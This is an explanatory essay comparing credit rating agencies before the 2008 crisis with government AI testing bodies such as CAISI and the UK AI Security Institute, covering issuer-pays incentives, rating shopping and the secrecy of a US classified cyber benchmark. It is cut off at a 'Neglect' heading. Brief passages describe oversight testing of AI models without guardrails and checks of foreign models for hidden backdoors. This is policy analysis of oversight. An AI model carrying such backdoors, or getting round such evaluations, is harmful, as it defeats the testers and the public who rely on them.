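# Credit rating agencies before 2008 and the risk of relying on one AI testing body

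## How credit ratings worked and what happened to them in 2007 and 2008

A credit rating agency is a company that grades bonds. Its letter grades, of which AAA is the highest, are opinions on how likely the borrower is to repay, or on how much the bond's holders should expect to lose. Before 2008, three agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, gave AAA to most of the bonds that Wall Street made out of American home loans. Starting in July 2007, they downgraded thousands of those bonds. Banks, insurers and pension funds that had bought them as nearly riskless now held investments that were losing value and that few people wanted. The panic that followed grew into the worst financial crisis since the Great Depression.

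People concerned with AI policy now cite the episode as a warning. Governments have set up bodies that test the most capable AI models, often before release, and developers, their customers and regulators may come to rely on one such body's judgment much as investors relied on AAA ratings. Whether the warning applies depends on what went wrong with the ratings, and people disagree about that. Some blame the practice of having bond sellers pay for ratings. Others blame a mistaken model that the agencies shared, or the laws that gave ratings official force. Still others think the comparison is misleading because rating bonds is too different from testing software.

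### What a rating claims

The grades below AAA are AA, A and BBB, each of which can carry a plus or minus. Grades from AAA down to BBB- count as "investment grade", and anything lower is "speculative grade", or junk. Moody's uses the same scale with different spellings (Aaa, Aa, A, Baa).

The same letter grade means slightly different things at different agencies, according to *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis* (2010), by the staff of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created in 2009 to explain the crisis. S&P and Fitch grade a bond by its probability of default. Moody's grades it by expected loss, which is the probability of default multiplied by the average share of their investment that holders lose if the bond defaults. A bond with a 2% chance of default, whose holders would then lose half their money, has an expected loss of 1%.

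Moody's ties its letter ratings to numbers. An Aaa bond should have an expected loss over five years of less than 0.0016%, or $16 on a $1 million bond. The ceiling for a Baa1 bond, which is still investment grade, is 0.605%, or $6,050, nearly 380 times as much. An Aaa rating is therefore a very strong claim, but nobody can check it against a single bond, because one failure may be bad luck. Showing that the grade was wrong takes a record of hundreds or thousands of Aaa bonds, and a new kind of bond has no such record yet.

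In practice, investors and regulators tended to treat the three agencies' grades as roughly equivalent. Moody's itself had partly departed from its published definition in how it calculated mortgage ratings below Aaa. Fortune's *Moody's Pays $864 Million to U.S., States Over Pre-Crisis Ratings* (2017) reported that the company agreed in January 2017 to pay nearly $864 million to settle with federal and state authorities over its mortgage ratings. According to the Justice Department, the Moody's group that rated mortgage securities had since 2001 used an internal tool that did not calculate expected loss for anything below Aaa. Its designers had built it to replicate an earlier model's grades.

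### Three agencies, not one

John Moody published the first ratings in 1909, in a book on American railroad bonds. Poor's Publishing followed in 1916, Standard Statistics in 1922 and Fitch in 1924. Poor's and Standard Statistics merged in 1941 to form Standard & Poor's. At first the agencies earned their money from investors' subscriptions. In the 1970s they switched to the issuer-pays model, in which the seller of a bond chooses the agency and pays it. Between 1997 and 2000 Fitch merged with three smaller rivals, IBCA, Duff & Phelps and Thomson BankWatch, leaving three large firms. By some accounts these firms issued about 98% of all ratings and collected 90% of the revenue, according to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011), the report of a two-year bipartisan inquiry by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

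Investors could consult three rating agencies, each with its own staff and separately built models, although some retellings wrongly describe a single trusted assessor. Most of the complex mortgage deals had ratings from at least two of the agencies. But the second rating seldom added new information. The commission wrote in *The CDO Machine*, a chapter of its final report, that the agencies' views "tended to be in sync".

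### From home loans to AAA bonds

A pool of risky loans can yield a bond that is supposed to lose $16 per $1 million because investors in the pool are ranked by the order in which they take losses. This ranking doesn't change the pool's total risk.

1. An investment bank, in this role called the arranger, gathers home loans into a pool. The borrowers' monthly payments are the pool's income.
2. The arranger sells bonds that draw on this income. They come in slices, or tranches, and each tranche has a fixed place in the queue. Money goes to the top tranche first, and losses fall on the bottom tranche first. The resulting bond is a residential mortgage-backed security (RMBS), or mortgage security for short.
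3. The arranger also sets up the pool so that it should earn more than it owes to the bondholders. The surplus supports an unrated "equity" tranche at the very bottom, which takes the first losses of all.
4. The rating agency judges how thick the cushion beneath each tranche has to be for that tranche to earn its grade.

In the commission staff's diagram of a typical deal, 80% of the mortgage security is rated AAA. On a $1 billion pool, the AAA holders lose nothing until losses pass $200 million. When a borrower defaults, the lender can recover part of the loan by selling the house. If these sales recover half of each defaulted loan, more than 40% of the pool has to default before the AAA holders lose money. Given that cushion, the AAA grade does not look obviously unreasonable. It rests on an estimate of how high losses could go, which the agencies made from past mortgage data.

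Rating a deal took several weeks. The arranger sent the agency a proposal and a "loan tape", a spreadsheet listing each loan's size, location and type, the borrower's credit score, and the loan's size relative to the value of the house. An analyst ran the tape through the agency's model, which projected how often such loans would end in foreclosure and how much each foreclosure would cost, and from this calculated how large a cushion the upper tranches needed. The analyst compared that cushion with the arranger's proposal, checked the cash flows and legal structure, and took a recommendation to a committee, which voted. The arranger could accept the result or appeal. The Senate investigators found that analysts and bankers often negotiated over how features of a deal would affect the grades of particular tranches.

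The lower tranches were harder to sell. A BBB tranche covers only a narrow range of the pool's losses. For example, if it starts to lose money when those losses reach 4% and is wiped out when they reach 7%, a fairly small rise in losses takes its holders from full payment to nothing. Few investors wanted that risk, even at a good rate of interest. "So we created the investor," a Credit Suisse banker told a conference of his colleagues, referring to the collateralized debt obligation, or CDO.

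A CDO repeats the procedure one level up. Its manager buys BBB and similar tranches from many different mortgage securities, pools them, and cuts the pool into tranches with a new queue. In the staff's diagram, 76% of the new bonds are AAA, so the arranger turned $100 million of BBB bonds into $76 million of AAA bonds, although no borrower had become more likely to pay. The justification was diversification. The agencies believed that when one BBB tranche failed, most of the others would hold, so losses would stop at the bottom of the new queue. If losses in all the mortgage pools passed 7% together, every BBB tranche would be wiped out and the CDO's AAA bonds would have no assets backing them.

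This second layer was weaker than the first for two further reasons. The agencies did not examine the home loans when they modeled CDOs. The Senate subcommittee found that they took the mortgage securities' existing ratings as given, so any error in the first rating carried over into the second. The pools were also much less varied than the word "diversification" suggests. The economists Benmelech and Dlugosz found in *Credit Rating Crisis* (2009) that, on average, 70% of the contents of CDOs of this type were mortgage and home equity securities, and another 19% were tranches of other CDOs that also depended on housing. Arrangers routinely sold CDO tranches to other CDOs. In Kleros Real Estate Funding III, a deal the commission traced, at least half of the tranches below AAA were sold to other CDOs.

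Moody's alone rated $4.7 trillion of mortgage securities and $736 billion of CDOs between 2000 and 2007, according to the commission's staff. By value, 90% of the mortgage securities and 84% of the CDOs were rated Aaa. HuffPost's *FCIC Testimony* covered a hearing at which the commission's chairman, Phil Angelides, said that Moody's had given a triple-A to 42,625 mortgage securities over those years, including 9,029 in 2006. Only six private companies in the United States held the same grade when the commission wrote its final report. In 2007 Moody's had about 15 analysts monitoring the mortgage securities it had already rated. Risk.net's *SEC hits out at agencies over RMBS* reported that staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, examined all three agencies and found that they had struggled to keep up with the flow of deals.

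### The collapse

American house prices peaked in 2006. Many recent borrowers had counted on refinancing before their interest rates rose, but they could not refinance once prices stopped climbing. By January 2007, borrowers were behind on payments for nearly 10% of subprime loans (loans to people with weak credit), a share 68% higher than a year before. By late February, 22 subprime lenders had shut down.

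The agencies kept issuing AAA ratings through the first half of 2007. They also lowered some older ratings. S&P downgraded 739 mortgage securities in those six months and Moody's about 480, spread over many days. In the first week of July, S&P issued more than 1,500 new mortgage ratings, about as many as it had been issuing in a month. The Senate subcommittee called the timing "troubling" and asked whether the agencies had rushed the deals through for the fees, but it did not establish that they had.

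On July 10, Moody's downgraded 399 subprime securities with an original value of $5.2 billion, and S&P put 612, worth $7.35 billion, on watch. Two days later S&P downgraded 498 of those. These sums were small compared with the trillions of dollars outstanding. The securities averaged about $12 million to $13 million each, as one would expect if the cuts fell mainly on the small tranches near the back of the line for payment. Arrangers had built the CDOs out of those tranches.

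CDO downgrades followed in the autumn. In an August email, Eric Kolchinsky, a managing director at Moody's, had described deals that closed in the spring as already heading for downgrade. In October Moody's downgraded more than 270 CDO securities with an original value of $10 billion. In December it downgraded another $14 billion and put $105 billion on watch. Over all of 2007 it lowered 8,725 ratings on bonds of this general kind and raised 1,954. S&P lowered more than 9,000 mortgage ratings in the second half of the year, and The New York Times reported in April 2008 that Fitch had also downgraded mortgage securities.

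On January 30, 2008, S&P downgraded or put on watch over 6,300 subprime securities and over 1,900 CDO securities, with a combined original value of about $534 billion. During 2008, downgrades spread from junior tranches to more senior ones, including large numbers of AAA tranches.

For example, in the summer of 2006 Goldman Sachs put together GSAMP 2006-S5, a $338 million pool of second mortgages to subprime borrowers. Moody's and S&P rated its safest slice, of $165 million, triple-A on August 17, 2006. Eight months later Moody's warned that it might lower the rating. According to The New York Times (2008), Moody's cut the slice to Baa on August 16, 2007, and to junk on December 4, less than sixteen months after rating it triple-A. It lowered the rating again the following April.

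Some downgrades came faster. Moody's and S&P both gave AAA ratings to tranches of Vertical ABS CDO 2007-1 in April 2007. Six months later most of its tranches were junk, and after a liquidation in 2008 the bonds originally rated AAA were worthless. The ratings of Delphinus CDO 2007-1 are harder to excuse. Moody's rated seven of its tranches AAA in July 2007, and S&P rated six AAA in August, after the first mass downgrades. All of those tranches were junk by the end of 2008.

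The Senate investigators published figures from BlackRock Solutions, a risk analysis firm, on mortgage securities originally rated AAA. Each cell gives the share that had fallen below investment grade by February 2010. Alt-A loans required little or no proof of income, and "option ARM" loans let borrowers pay so little each month that their debt could grow.

| Year of issue | Prime, fixed rate | Alt-A, fixed rate | Option ARM | Subprime |
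|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 3% | 10% | 50% | 11% |
| 2005 | 39% | 73% | 76% | 53% |
| 2006 | 81% | 96% | 97% | 93% |
| 2007 | 92% | 98% | 97% | 91% |

The year a bond was issued matters more here than the kind of loan behind it. Of the subprime bonds issued in 2004, 89% still had an investment-grade rating six years later, compared with 8% of the 2007 bonds backed by loans to borrowers with good credit. The agencies' mistakes were therefore not limited to subprime borrowers.

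By the commission staff's count, the agencies downgraded $2.5 trillion of mortgage securities and $564 billion of CDOs. Those amounts equal a little over half of the mortgage securities and about three quarters of the CDOs that Moody's had rated since 2000. A downgrade is a changed opinion and not in itself a loss. An actual failure to pay promised principal is called an impairment, and the two should be counted separately.

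A downgrade could still do a lot of damage. Some investors had to sell any bond that lost its investment grade, all at the same time and in a market with hardly any buyers. Insurers that had guaranteed the bonds lost their own high ratings, which entitled their trading partners to demand cash. Benmelech and Dlugosz calculated that by October 2008 CDOs of this kind accounted for 42% of financial institutions' write-downs worldwide. Citigroup had written off $34.1 billion on them, the insurer AIG $33.2 billion and Merrill Lynch $26.1 billion.

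Raymond McDaniel, the chief executive of Moody's, told the Senate that the agencies could not have seen the trouble sooner. According to *Testimony of Raymond W. McDaniel*, the loans behind the 2006 bonds at first performed as Moody's expected, much like subprime loans in the recession of the early 2000s, and only data from the second quarter of 2007 made the trouble clear. The Senate subcommittee found that by 2006 both Moody's and S&P knew their mortgage and CDO ratings were inaccurate. They had revised their models to correct this but did not run the revised models on the bonds they had already rated. McDaniel may well be right about early loan performance, but that does not answer the subcommittee's finding, because the agencies could have used their new models to recheck those bonds without waiting for borrowers to default.

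### What the inquiries concluded

In its final report, published in January 2011, the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission called the agencies' failures "essential cogs in the wheel of financial destruction" and wrote, "This crisis could not have happened without the rating agencies." Four members of the commission dissented from the report, as the Yale Journal on Regulation noted. In April 2011 the Senate subcommittee called inaccurate AAA ratings "a key cause of the financial crisis" and wrote that the mass downgrades were, "perhaps more than any other single event", the immediate trigger. The subcommittee's press release, *Senate Investigations Subcommittee Releases Levin-Coburn Report On the Financial Crisis* (2011), omitted the "perhaps" and named the July downgrades as the most immediate cause. The release also claimed that over 90% of all AAA ratings on mortgage securities from 2006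 and 2007 had fallen to junk. The report made that claim only for subprime, and its table puts the figure for prime fixed-rate bonds from 2006 at 81%.

The agencies faced two charges. The first was that they gave the grades without which arrangers could not have sold the bonds and lenders would have made fewer of the loans. The second was that they withdrew those grades suddenly. S&P answered the second charge in a statement printed in HousingWire's *Credit ratings agencies a 'key cause' of the financial crisis*, saying that its downgrades "reflected the unprecedented deterioration in credit quality, but were not a cause of it". That is fair, since the borrowers were defaulting whatever S&P thought of them, and the commission also named the fall in house prices, not the downgrades, as the spark. But this answer does not defend the original grades. About those, S&P said only that it was disappointed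 and that, like many others, it had not foreseen the speed and extent of the housing downturn.

Both inquiries attributed the wrong grades to the same three features. The firms that wanted the ratings paid for them and could take their business elsewhere. The models lacked data on how the new kinds of loan would perform. Regulations required or rewarded holding highly rated bonds, which created demand for the high ratings themselves. The subcommittee called the payment system "one significant cause", listed the models among "additional factors", and described the regulations as compounding the rest. This order shows what the subcommittee emphasized, but neither inquiry tried to work out how much difference any one feature would have made without the others. That would have been hard to do from their evidence, which came mostly from Moody's and S&P, because both firms were paid by the same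 clients, had the same gaps in their data and held the same official status throughout the period.

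## What government AI testing bodies do and who relies on their results

A government AI testing body tries to find out what harm people could do with a new model, ideally before the developer releases it. The best known are the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States and the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in Britain. Neither grades models on a scale like the AAA-to-junk scale used for credit ratings. The closest thing to an official label is "covered frontier model", a category that the US government created in June 2026. The label is a warning that a model is so good at hacking that officials want to see it early.

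### CAISI

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department's standards agency. It began under the Biden administration as the AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI in June 2025. According to the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence*, President Trump signed an order on September 29, 2026 that replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" throughout the executive branch, so CAISI's official name is now CAISSI.

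According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center's job is to lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, "such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also examines foreign models, including for hidden backdoors.

American developers give CAISI access to their models by agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in 2024. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these promised access to major new models before and after release but did not provide for public reporting of the results. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements too, according to Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026), and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated theirs to fit the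 Trump administration's priorities. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, the Miami Herald reported.

Government testers can get access to models that ordinary customers don't have. CAISI planned to test versions of the models without their guardrails, according to Particle.news' *U.S. Will Test Frontier AI Before Release as Security Reviews Expand*. If an ordinary user asks a model to help break into a computer network, it may refuse, which reveals little about whether it could have done it. Testing without guardrails measures the model's ability separately from its tendency to refuse. Microsoft also agreed to develop shared datasets and testing workflows with government scientists, according to Geo News' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*, so a company under test helps build some of the tests.

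Taxpayers fund CAISI through the Commerce Department, and it has less money than its British counterpart. Its duties are not written into law, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes, so an administration can change them without asking Congress. CAISI was in a weak position in late 2026. Its director, Chris Fall, had resigned after about three months, according to The Next Web's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*. In November, an Associated Press story carried in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described CAISI as a "tiny" division that still had no permanent leader. PBS News' version of the story, *AP sources* (2026), reported that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

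### The classified test under Executive Order 14409

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which set up a second process alongside CAISI's. The order assigns the work to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, the government's electronic intelligence service), and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). NIST has only a consulting role.

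The three agencies must develop a classified benchmark of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the score at which a model counts as a covered frontier model. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, and the two sides then choose which "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, will get the model early. Under the order, the 30 days run up to this early release, although news reports often describe them as running up to the later public release.

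The NSA helps build the benchmark, and its director makes the official "determination" after consulting other officials. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists interpreted this as letting one person both set the standard and decide which models meet it, "with no outside validation". It proposed that federally funded research centers such as MITRE assess the standards, while the government keeps the final decision.

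In the order, "such a determination" could mean the choice of threshold, the designation of a particular model, or both. Senator Ted Budd (2026), in *CAISI Letter*, instead took it to cover when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. On any of these readings, everyone with a part in the decision works for the government.

The benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that was unusually helpful to someone making a biological weapon but mediocre at breaking into computers would not meet the threshold. CAISI still handles biological and chemical risks under its separate agreements.

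Developers may decline to take part, because the order does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". According to the Congressional Research Service, the arrangement could leave gaps if major developers refuse, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. The order also provides no new money, so the agencies have to pay for the work out of existing budgets.

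It is harder to say how free a developer is to refuse in practice, because the government had other powers and used export controls that same month to take two Anthropic models off the market. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, citing CNBC, also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic would need explicit government approval for their lists of early-access partners. A White House official told CNBC that participation was voluntary and that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases".

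### What the public can see

The agencies finished the framework on time, by August 1, 2026. On August 4, officials presented it to companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, and said they would not publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, called the decision "baffling", as Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. He objected to having "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

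The secrecy may also discourage companies that were not at the briefing from opting in, because they know so little about the review, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). Before the briefing, Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the framework would probably mirror the evaluations already under way. But Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026) noted that the White House had not disclosed the metrics or said when companies would start using them.

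On September 3, Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* that federal agencies had been sued over how little they had revealed about their testing. The article also included criticism of the framework from Protect Democracy, an advocacy group. A week later, the framework was still not public, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

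Accounts of CAISI's own reporting conflict. On June 9, 2026, The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government put the new order into effect. They included Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who advises the president on cybersecurity. CAISI would continue to test models internally, according to the summary in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Some officials thought the order was giving CAISI's existing work to a new group. On June 26, Budd wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, asking them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". By November, the Associated Press was reporting that CAISI had stopped publishing altogether.

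CAISI has still published some work since the reported instruction. NIST lists its assessments of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, two models that Z.ai released in June and August 2026, after the instruction. It also lists a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks, which is open for public comment until February 2027. The pause may have been narrower than the reports suggested, or officials may have made exceptions. Z.ai is a Chinese company, however, and neither assessment covers an American model. An American company deciding whether to use GLM-5.3 can look up CAISI's assessment of it, but not an American model's score on the classified benchmark.

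### UK AISI and the question of who tests first

The British government set up its institute, UK AISI, in 2023, after the first international summit on AI safety. UK AISI tests the most advanced models for their capabilities and for the risk of misuse. Leading developers have let it do so before release, though they are not obliged to. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), Bloomberg has called it the world's best-funded government-backed AI body.

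The British and American testers worked as partners for some time. NIST (2025) reported in September that the two bodies had jointly found security problems in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, and that both companies had described the improvements they made as a result. CAISI and UK AISI also belong to an international network of government testing bodies, which has ten members according to NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations*.

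A year later, on September 24, 2026, Politico reported that the White House, through Cairncross's office, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, so it does not rest only on anonymous American sources. A senior administration official explained the policy to Politico by saying "Because they're American companies", and said the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before partners got the models.

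Anthropic had already held back Mythos 5.1, a new version of a model known for finding software flaws. Stan reported that Henry de Zoete, the director of UK AISI, had acknowledged the lack of access. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute.

Such a request can change the order of the tests and also delay any second opinion until customers are already using a model. If American testers keep the model until shortly before its release, British testers have little or no time to examine it beforehand.

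On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request and that developers could again give Britain early access. Representatives for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about this, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), so the evidence for the reversal is weaker than the evidence for the request. Either way, the episode showed that British access to American models depends on the goodwill of both the developers and Washington.

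### Who uses the results

Developers use the results most directly. They learn where their safeguards fail and can fix them before release, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. US security agencies use the results of the classified benchmark to decide which models they want to see early. Government purchasing may also come to depend on test results. NIST lists an agreement for CAISI to support the evaluation of AI that the General Services Administration, the federal purchasing agency, buys for a government service called USAi. Businesses can use the published assessments of Chinese models, and Budd gave this as one reason for wanting CAISI to keep publishing.

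The table below sets the rating agencies as they were before 2008 beside the government testing bodies of December 2026.

| | Credit rating agency | Government AI testing body |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The seller of the bond | Taxpayers |
| Who chooses the assessor | The seller of the bond | The government names the body; the developer may decline to take part |
| What is measured | Probability of default, or expected loss | Dangerous capabilities (hacking, biological, chemical) and weaknesses in safeguards; hacking only under Executive Order 14409 |
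| How many cases it has judged | Moody's gave its top grade to 42,625 mortgage securities from 2000 to 2007 | CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 |
| Whether outcomes can be checked | Bonds have payment dates, and anyone can compare past ratings with defaults | Models have no equivalent of a payment date; misuse may come to light later; the US cyber benchmark is classified |
| Who uses the verdict | Investors, banks, insurers and regulators | Developers, security agencies and, for published assessments, businesses; federal buyers under a CAISI agreement |

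## The view that the agencies failed because issuers paid them

Bond sellers paid for credit ratings, whereas taxpayers pay for government AI tests. People who blame the ratings collapse on the issuer-pays arrangement think this is the most important difference between the two. Levin (2010), in *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin*, compared the arrangement to one side in a court case paying the judge's salary. Levin, who chaired the Senate subcommittee that investigated the agencies, thought they had let Wall Street influence their analysis "for the money".

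Payment by issuers could have inflated ratings in several ways, and the evidence for some is much stronger than for others. In rating shopping, every agency gives its honest opinion and the issuer uses the most favorable one. In catering, an agency relaxes its standards to win the deal. In neglect, an agency spends too little on analysis, because careful work costs money and brings in no extra business.

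### Shopping among honest opinions

Shopping can inflate ratings even if everyone at the agencies is honest. Suppose a $1 billion pool of home loans can safely support $700 million of AAA bonds. The agencies' models are right on average but imperfect, so each agency is equally likely to arrive at $660 million or $740 million, independently of the others.

If each agency is equally likely to allow $740 million or $660 million of AAA bonds, independently of the others, an arranger who asks one agency will get $700 million on average. An arranger who asks two and hires the one that allows more will get $740 million unless both allow only $660 million, which happens one time in four, so the average rises to $720 million. With three agencies to choose from, it rises to $730 million.

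The economists Skreta and Veldkamp built a model on this logic in 2009, in which ratings inflation depends on how complex the bond is. Agencies that study a simple bond reach nearly the same estimate, so an issuer gains little by asking several of them. Their estimates for a complex bond differ more. If the two possible estimates in the example were $580 million and $820 million, the higher of two would average $760 million and the highest of three $790 million. The inflation would triple, even though the agencies would be as honest as before and still right on average.

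Investors could correct for this if they knew how many agencies the arranger had asked, but they often could not find out before the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) explains that an arranger who disliked an agency's rating could pay a small fee to break the contract and keep the rating hidden.

But shopping has much less effect when investors want more than one rating. If they insist on AAA from two of the three agencies in the example, the AAA tranche can only be as large as the second-highest estimate, which averages $700 million, so shopping no longer inflates the tranche on average. Griffin and colleagues found that 84.7% of the AAA CDO debt, by value, rated by Moody's or S&P between 1997 and 2007 had ratings from both.

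They also tested the ratings-shopping explanation directly, using 2,790 CDOs. If the agencies had held to their standards, a tranche that satisfied both Moody's and S&P should have been safer than one that satisfied only one of them. Investors evidently believed this, because they accepted lower yields on AAA tranches with two ratings, but those tranches defaulted more often than AAA tranches with one.

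Arrangers did shop for ratings, as McDaniel, the Moody's chief executive, agreed at the Senate hearing. Eric Kolchinsky, who ran the Moody's team that rated CDOs of mortgage securities, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that he had managed to refuse just one especially questionable deal. The banker took it to another agency and still got the two AAA ratings he wanted. If the agencies all knew that a refusal would end this way, they had a reason to stop refusing, and their opinions were no longer independent of what the arranger wanted.

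### Catering to the client

Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro modeled this temptation in *The Credit Ratings Game* (2012). In their model, an agency privately learns whether a bond is good or bad, but it collects its fee only if the issuer accepts the rating. Some investors take ratings at face value. If an overrated bond fails, the agency's reputation suffers and it loses future profits. It therefore pays to inflate a rating when

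fee > chance of being found out × future profits lost.

Fees for rating a mortgage security or CDO ran from $50,000 to more than $1 million, according to a 2010 memo from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. Suppose an agency can earn a $500,000 fee only by inflating a rating, and would lose $4 million in future profits if caught. With a 20% chance of being caught, the expected loss is $800,000, so the agency does better by rating honestly. In a boom, few bonds fail, even bad ones, so an inflated rating is less likely to be discovered. If the chance falls to 10%, the expected loss is $400,000, which is less than the fee. A new competitor can have the same effect. If it takes half of the agency's future business, the agency has only $2 million to lose, and the expected loss is $400,000 even with a 20% chance of being caught.

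The Senate investigators found many documents that fit this explanation. In May 2004 S&P lost a large deal to Moody's because it had asked for a cushion at least 10% bigger than Moody's had, and an employee wrote that S&P needed to address the problem before the next deals. In March 2005 a research director, Frank Parisi, wrote that S&P could have released a new version of its mortgage model months earlier if it had not needed to "massage" its figures for subprime and Alt-A loans to protect its market share. In 2006 a UBS banker heard that a tougher mortgage model was coming and warned S&P that the new model was "gonna kill your resi biz" and might force his bank to use only Moody's and Fitch.

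Moody's came under the same kind of pressure. In February 2007 a Chase banker complained that Moody's rating would be three notches below a competitor's. A Moody's manager replied that a colleague was looking into adjustments to the methodology that should help. Moody's tracked its market share closely, and one group had a target of 95% of the CDO market. In October 2007, when Moody's was downgrading CDOs every day, managers were asked by email whether a fall to 94% of deals was "any reason for concern".

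*Statement of Richard Michalek* (Michalek, 2010) gives the most detailed account of how this pressure reached individual analysts. Michalek was a lawyer who reviewed CDO documents at Moody's from 1999 to 2007. After Brian Clarkson took charge of structured finance, the division that rated mortgage securities and CDOs, he visited the investment banks that brought in the most business and then called in the group's lawyers one at a time. Clarkson told Michalek that the banks had named him as one of the "difficult" analysts, who made too many comments on deal documents, and asked him for a reason not to fire him. Michalek's bonus shrank that year, and he cut back his comments.

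A colleague, whom he calls Lawyer X, had a reputation for skipping large parts of the documents. Banks began to request Lawyer X and to cite deals that Lawyer X had approved as precedents for their next ones. For example, most of the Moody's lawyers wanted investors to be able to remove a CDO's manager for negligence. A banker who disliked this would find a recent deal that required "gross negligence", and Lawyer X had usually reviewed it.

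In 2002 or 2003 Michalek compared the later ratings of the deals he had worked on with those of Lawyer X's deals, and found that Lawyer X's had done markedly worse. He could not say whether his own reviews had helped, he had been lucky, or the most aggressive banks had sought out Lawyer X.

Several banks also asked Moody's to keep Michalek off their deals, and his superior at the time confirmed this to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. Yuri Yoshizawa, a senior manager at Moody's, acknowledged that she had removed analysts from some banks' deals after complaints, but said she did it to protect the analysts from abusive bankers. When senators asked whether she had ever barred an abusive banker instead, she could not recall doing so.

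Some of the documents are weaker evidence than they first appear. In June 2007 Merrill Lynch agreed to pay a higher fee for the rating of a CDO called Belden Point, on the understanding that Moody's would work towards "some middle ground with respect to the ratings". This looks like an offer to buy a rating, but Moody's had told Merrill that its analysis was independent of the fee. Levin disclosed this after the subcommittee received a longer version of the exchange the day before its hearing. The emails also include objections from inside the agencies. In June 2005 Parisi himself called bending the criteria to win a deal "a bad idea" that put all of S&P at risk.

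S&P's president told Congress in October 2008 that the SEC had found no evidence of S&P compromising its standards to please issuers. The SEC had examined more than two million emails. In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang (2009) conceded that the evidence of mishandling consisted mainly of a few embarrassing emails. Investigators who search millions of emails will probably find some bad ones at any large firm, so Griffin and Tang looked at the ratings themselves.

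They collected data on 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007, including what S&P's own model had calculated for each. To check that the model was reasonable, they built a simple simulation, whose results had a correlation of 0.82 with the model's. But the share of each CDO that the model would allow to be AAA had a correlation of only 0.49 with the share that S&P actually rated AAA.

In 84% of the CDOs, the actual AAA share was larger than the model allowed. The average difference was 12.1 percentage points, or $121 million on a $1 billion deal. S&P raised the average AAA share from 42.6% to 69.4% for the fifth of CDOs with the lowest shares in the model, but added almost nothing for the fifth with the highest, where the model already allowed about 85%.

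Griffin and Tang found that good reasons for departing from the model, such as an unusually able CDO manager or insurance that the model left out, did not explain the analysts' adjustments. CDOs with larger adjustments also suffered worse downgrades later, whereas one would expect milder downgrades if the analysts had been correcting the model's mistakes.

S&P also departed from its published standard for AAA default rates. Only 1.4% of the AAA CDOs issued before April 2007 met that standard, and more than 90% met only the standard for AA. This departure mattered less than the adjustments because it added 2.7 percentage points to the average AAA share. Griffin and Tang estimated that if S&P had followed both its model and its default standard, the average AAA tranche would have been rated BBB. At the yields of the time, that difference in rating was worth about $86 billion across the 916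 deals.

A comparison within S&P can show that it overrode its model, but not that it did so because of competition. Griffin and colleagues also compared S&P with Moody's, using 716 CDOs for which they had both agencies' assumptions. The agencies' estimates for the same deal differed on average by 30.3% for default probability and 57.2% for default correlation, yet they usually gave AAA to exactly the same amount of each deal.

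The agencies' adjustments to their models' results help explain how this happened. When Moody's assumptions allowed 10% more AAA than S&P's, S&P allowed about 7% more than its own model did. When S&P was the more lenient agency, Moody's went about 3.5% above its own model. These upward adjustments predicted later downgrades, which suggests the agencies weren't just learning from each other's opinions, as they reasonably might. The agency that had originally thought a deal riskier also downgraded it more later, so the assessment it had set aside was the better one.

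This is good evidence of catering, but it does not show that catering caused most of the damage. In the CDOs where the model allowed the most AAA bonds, S&P made almost no adjustments, so whatever was wrong with those ratings was already in the model or its input data.

### Neglect

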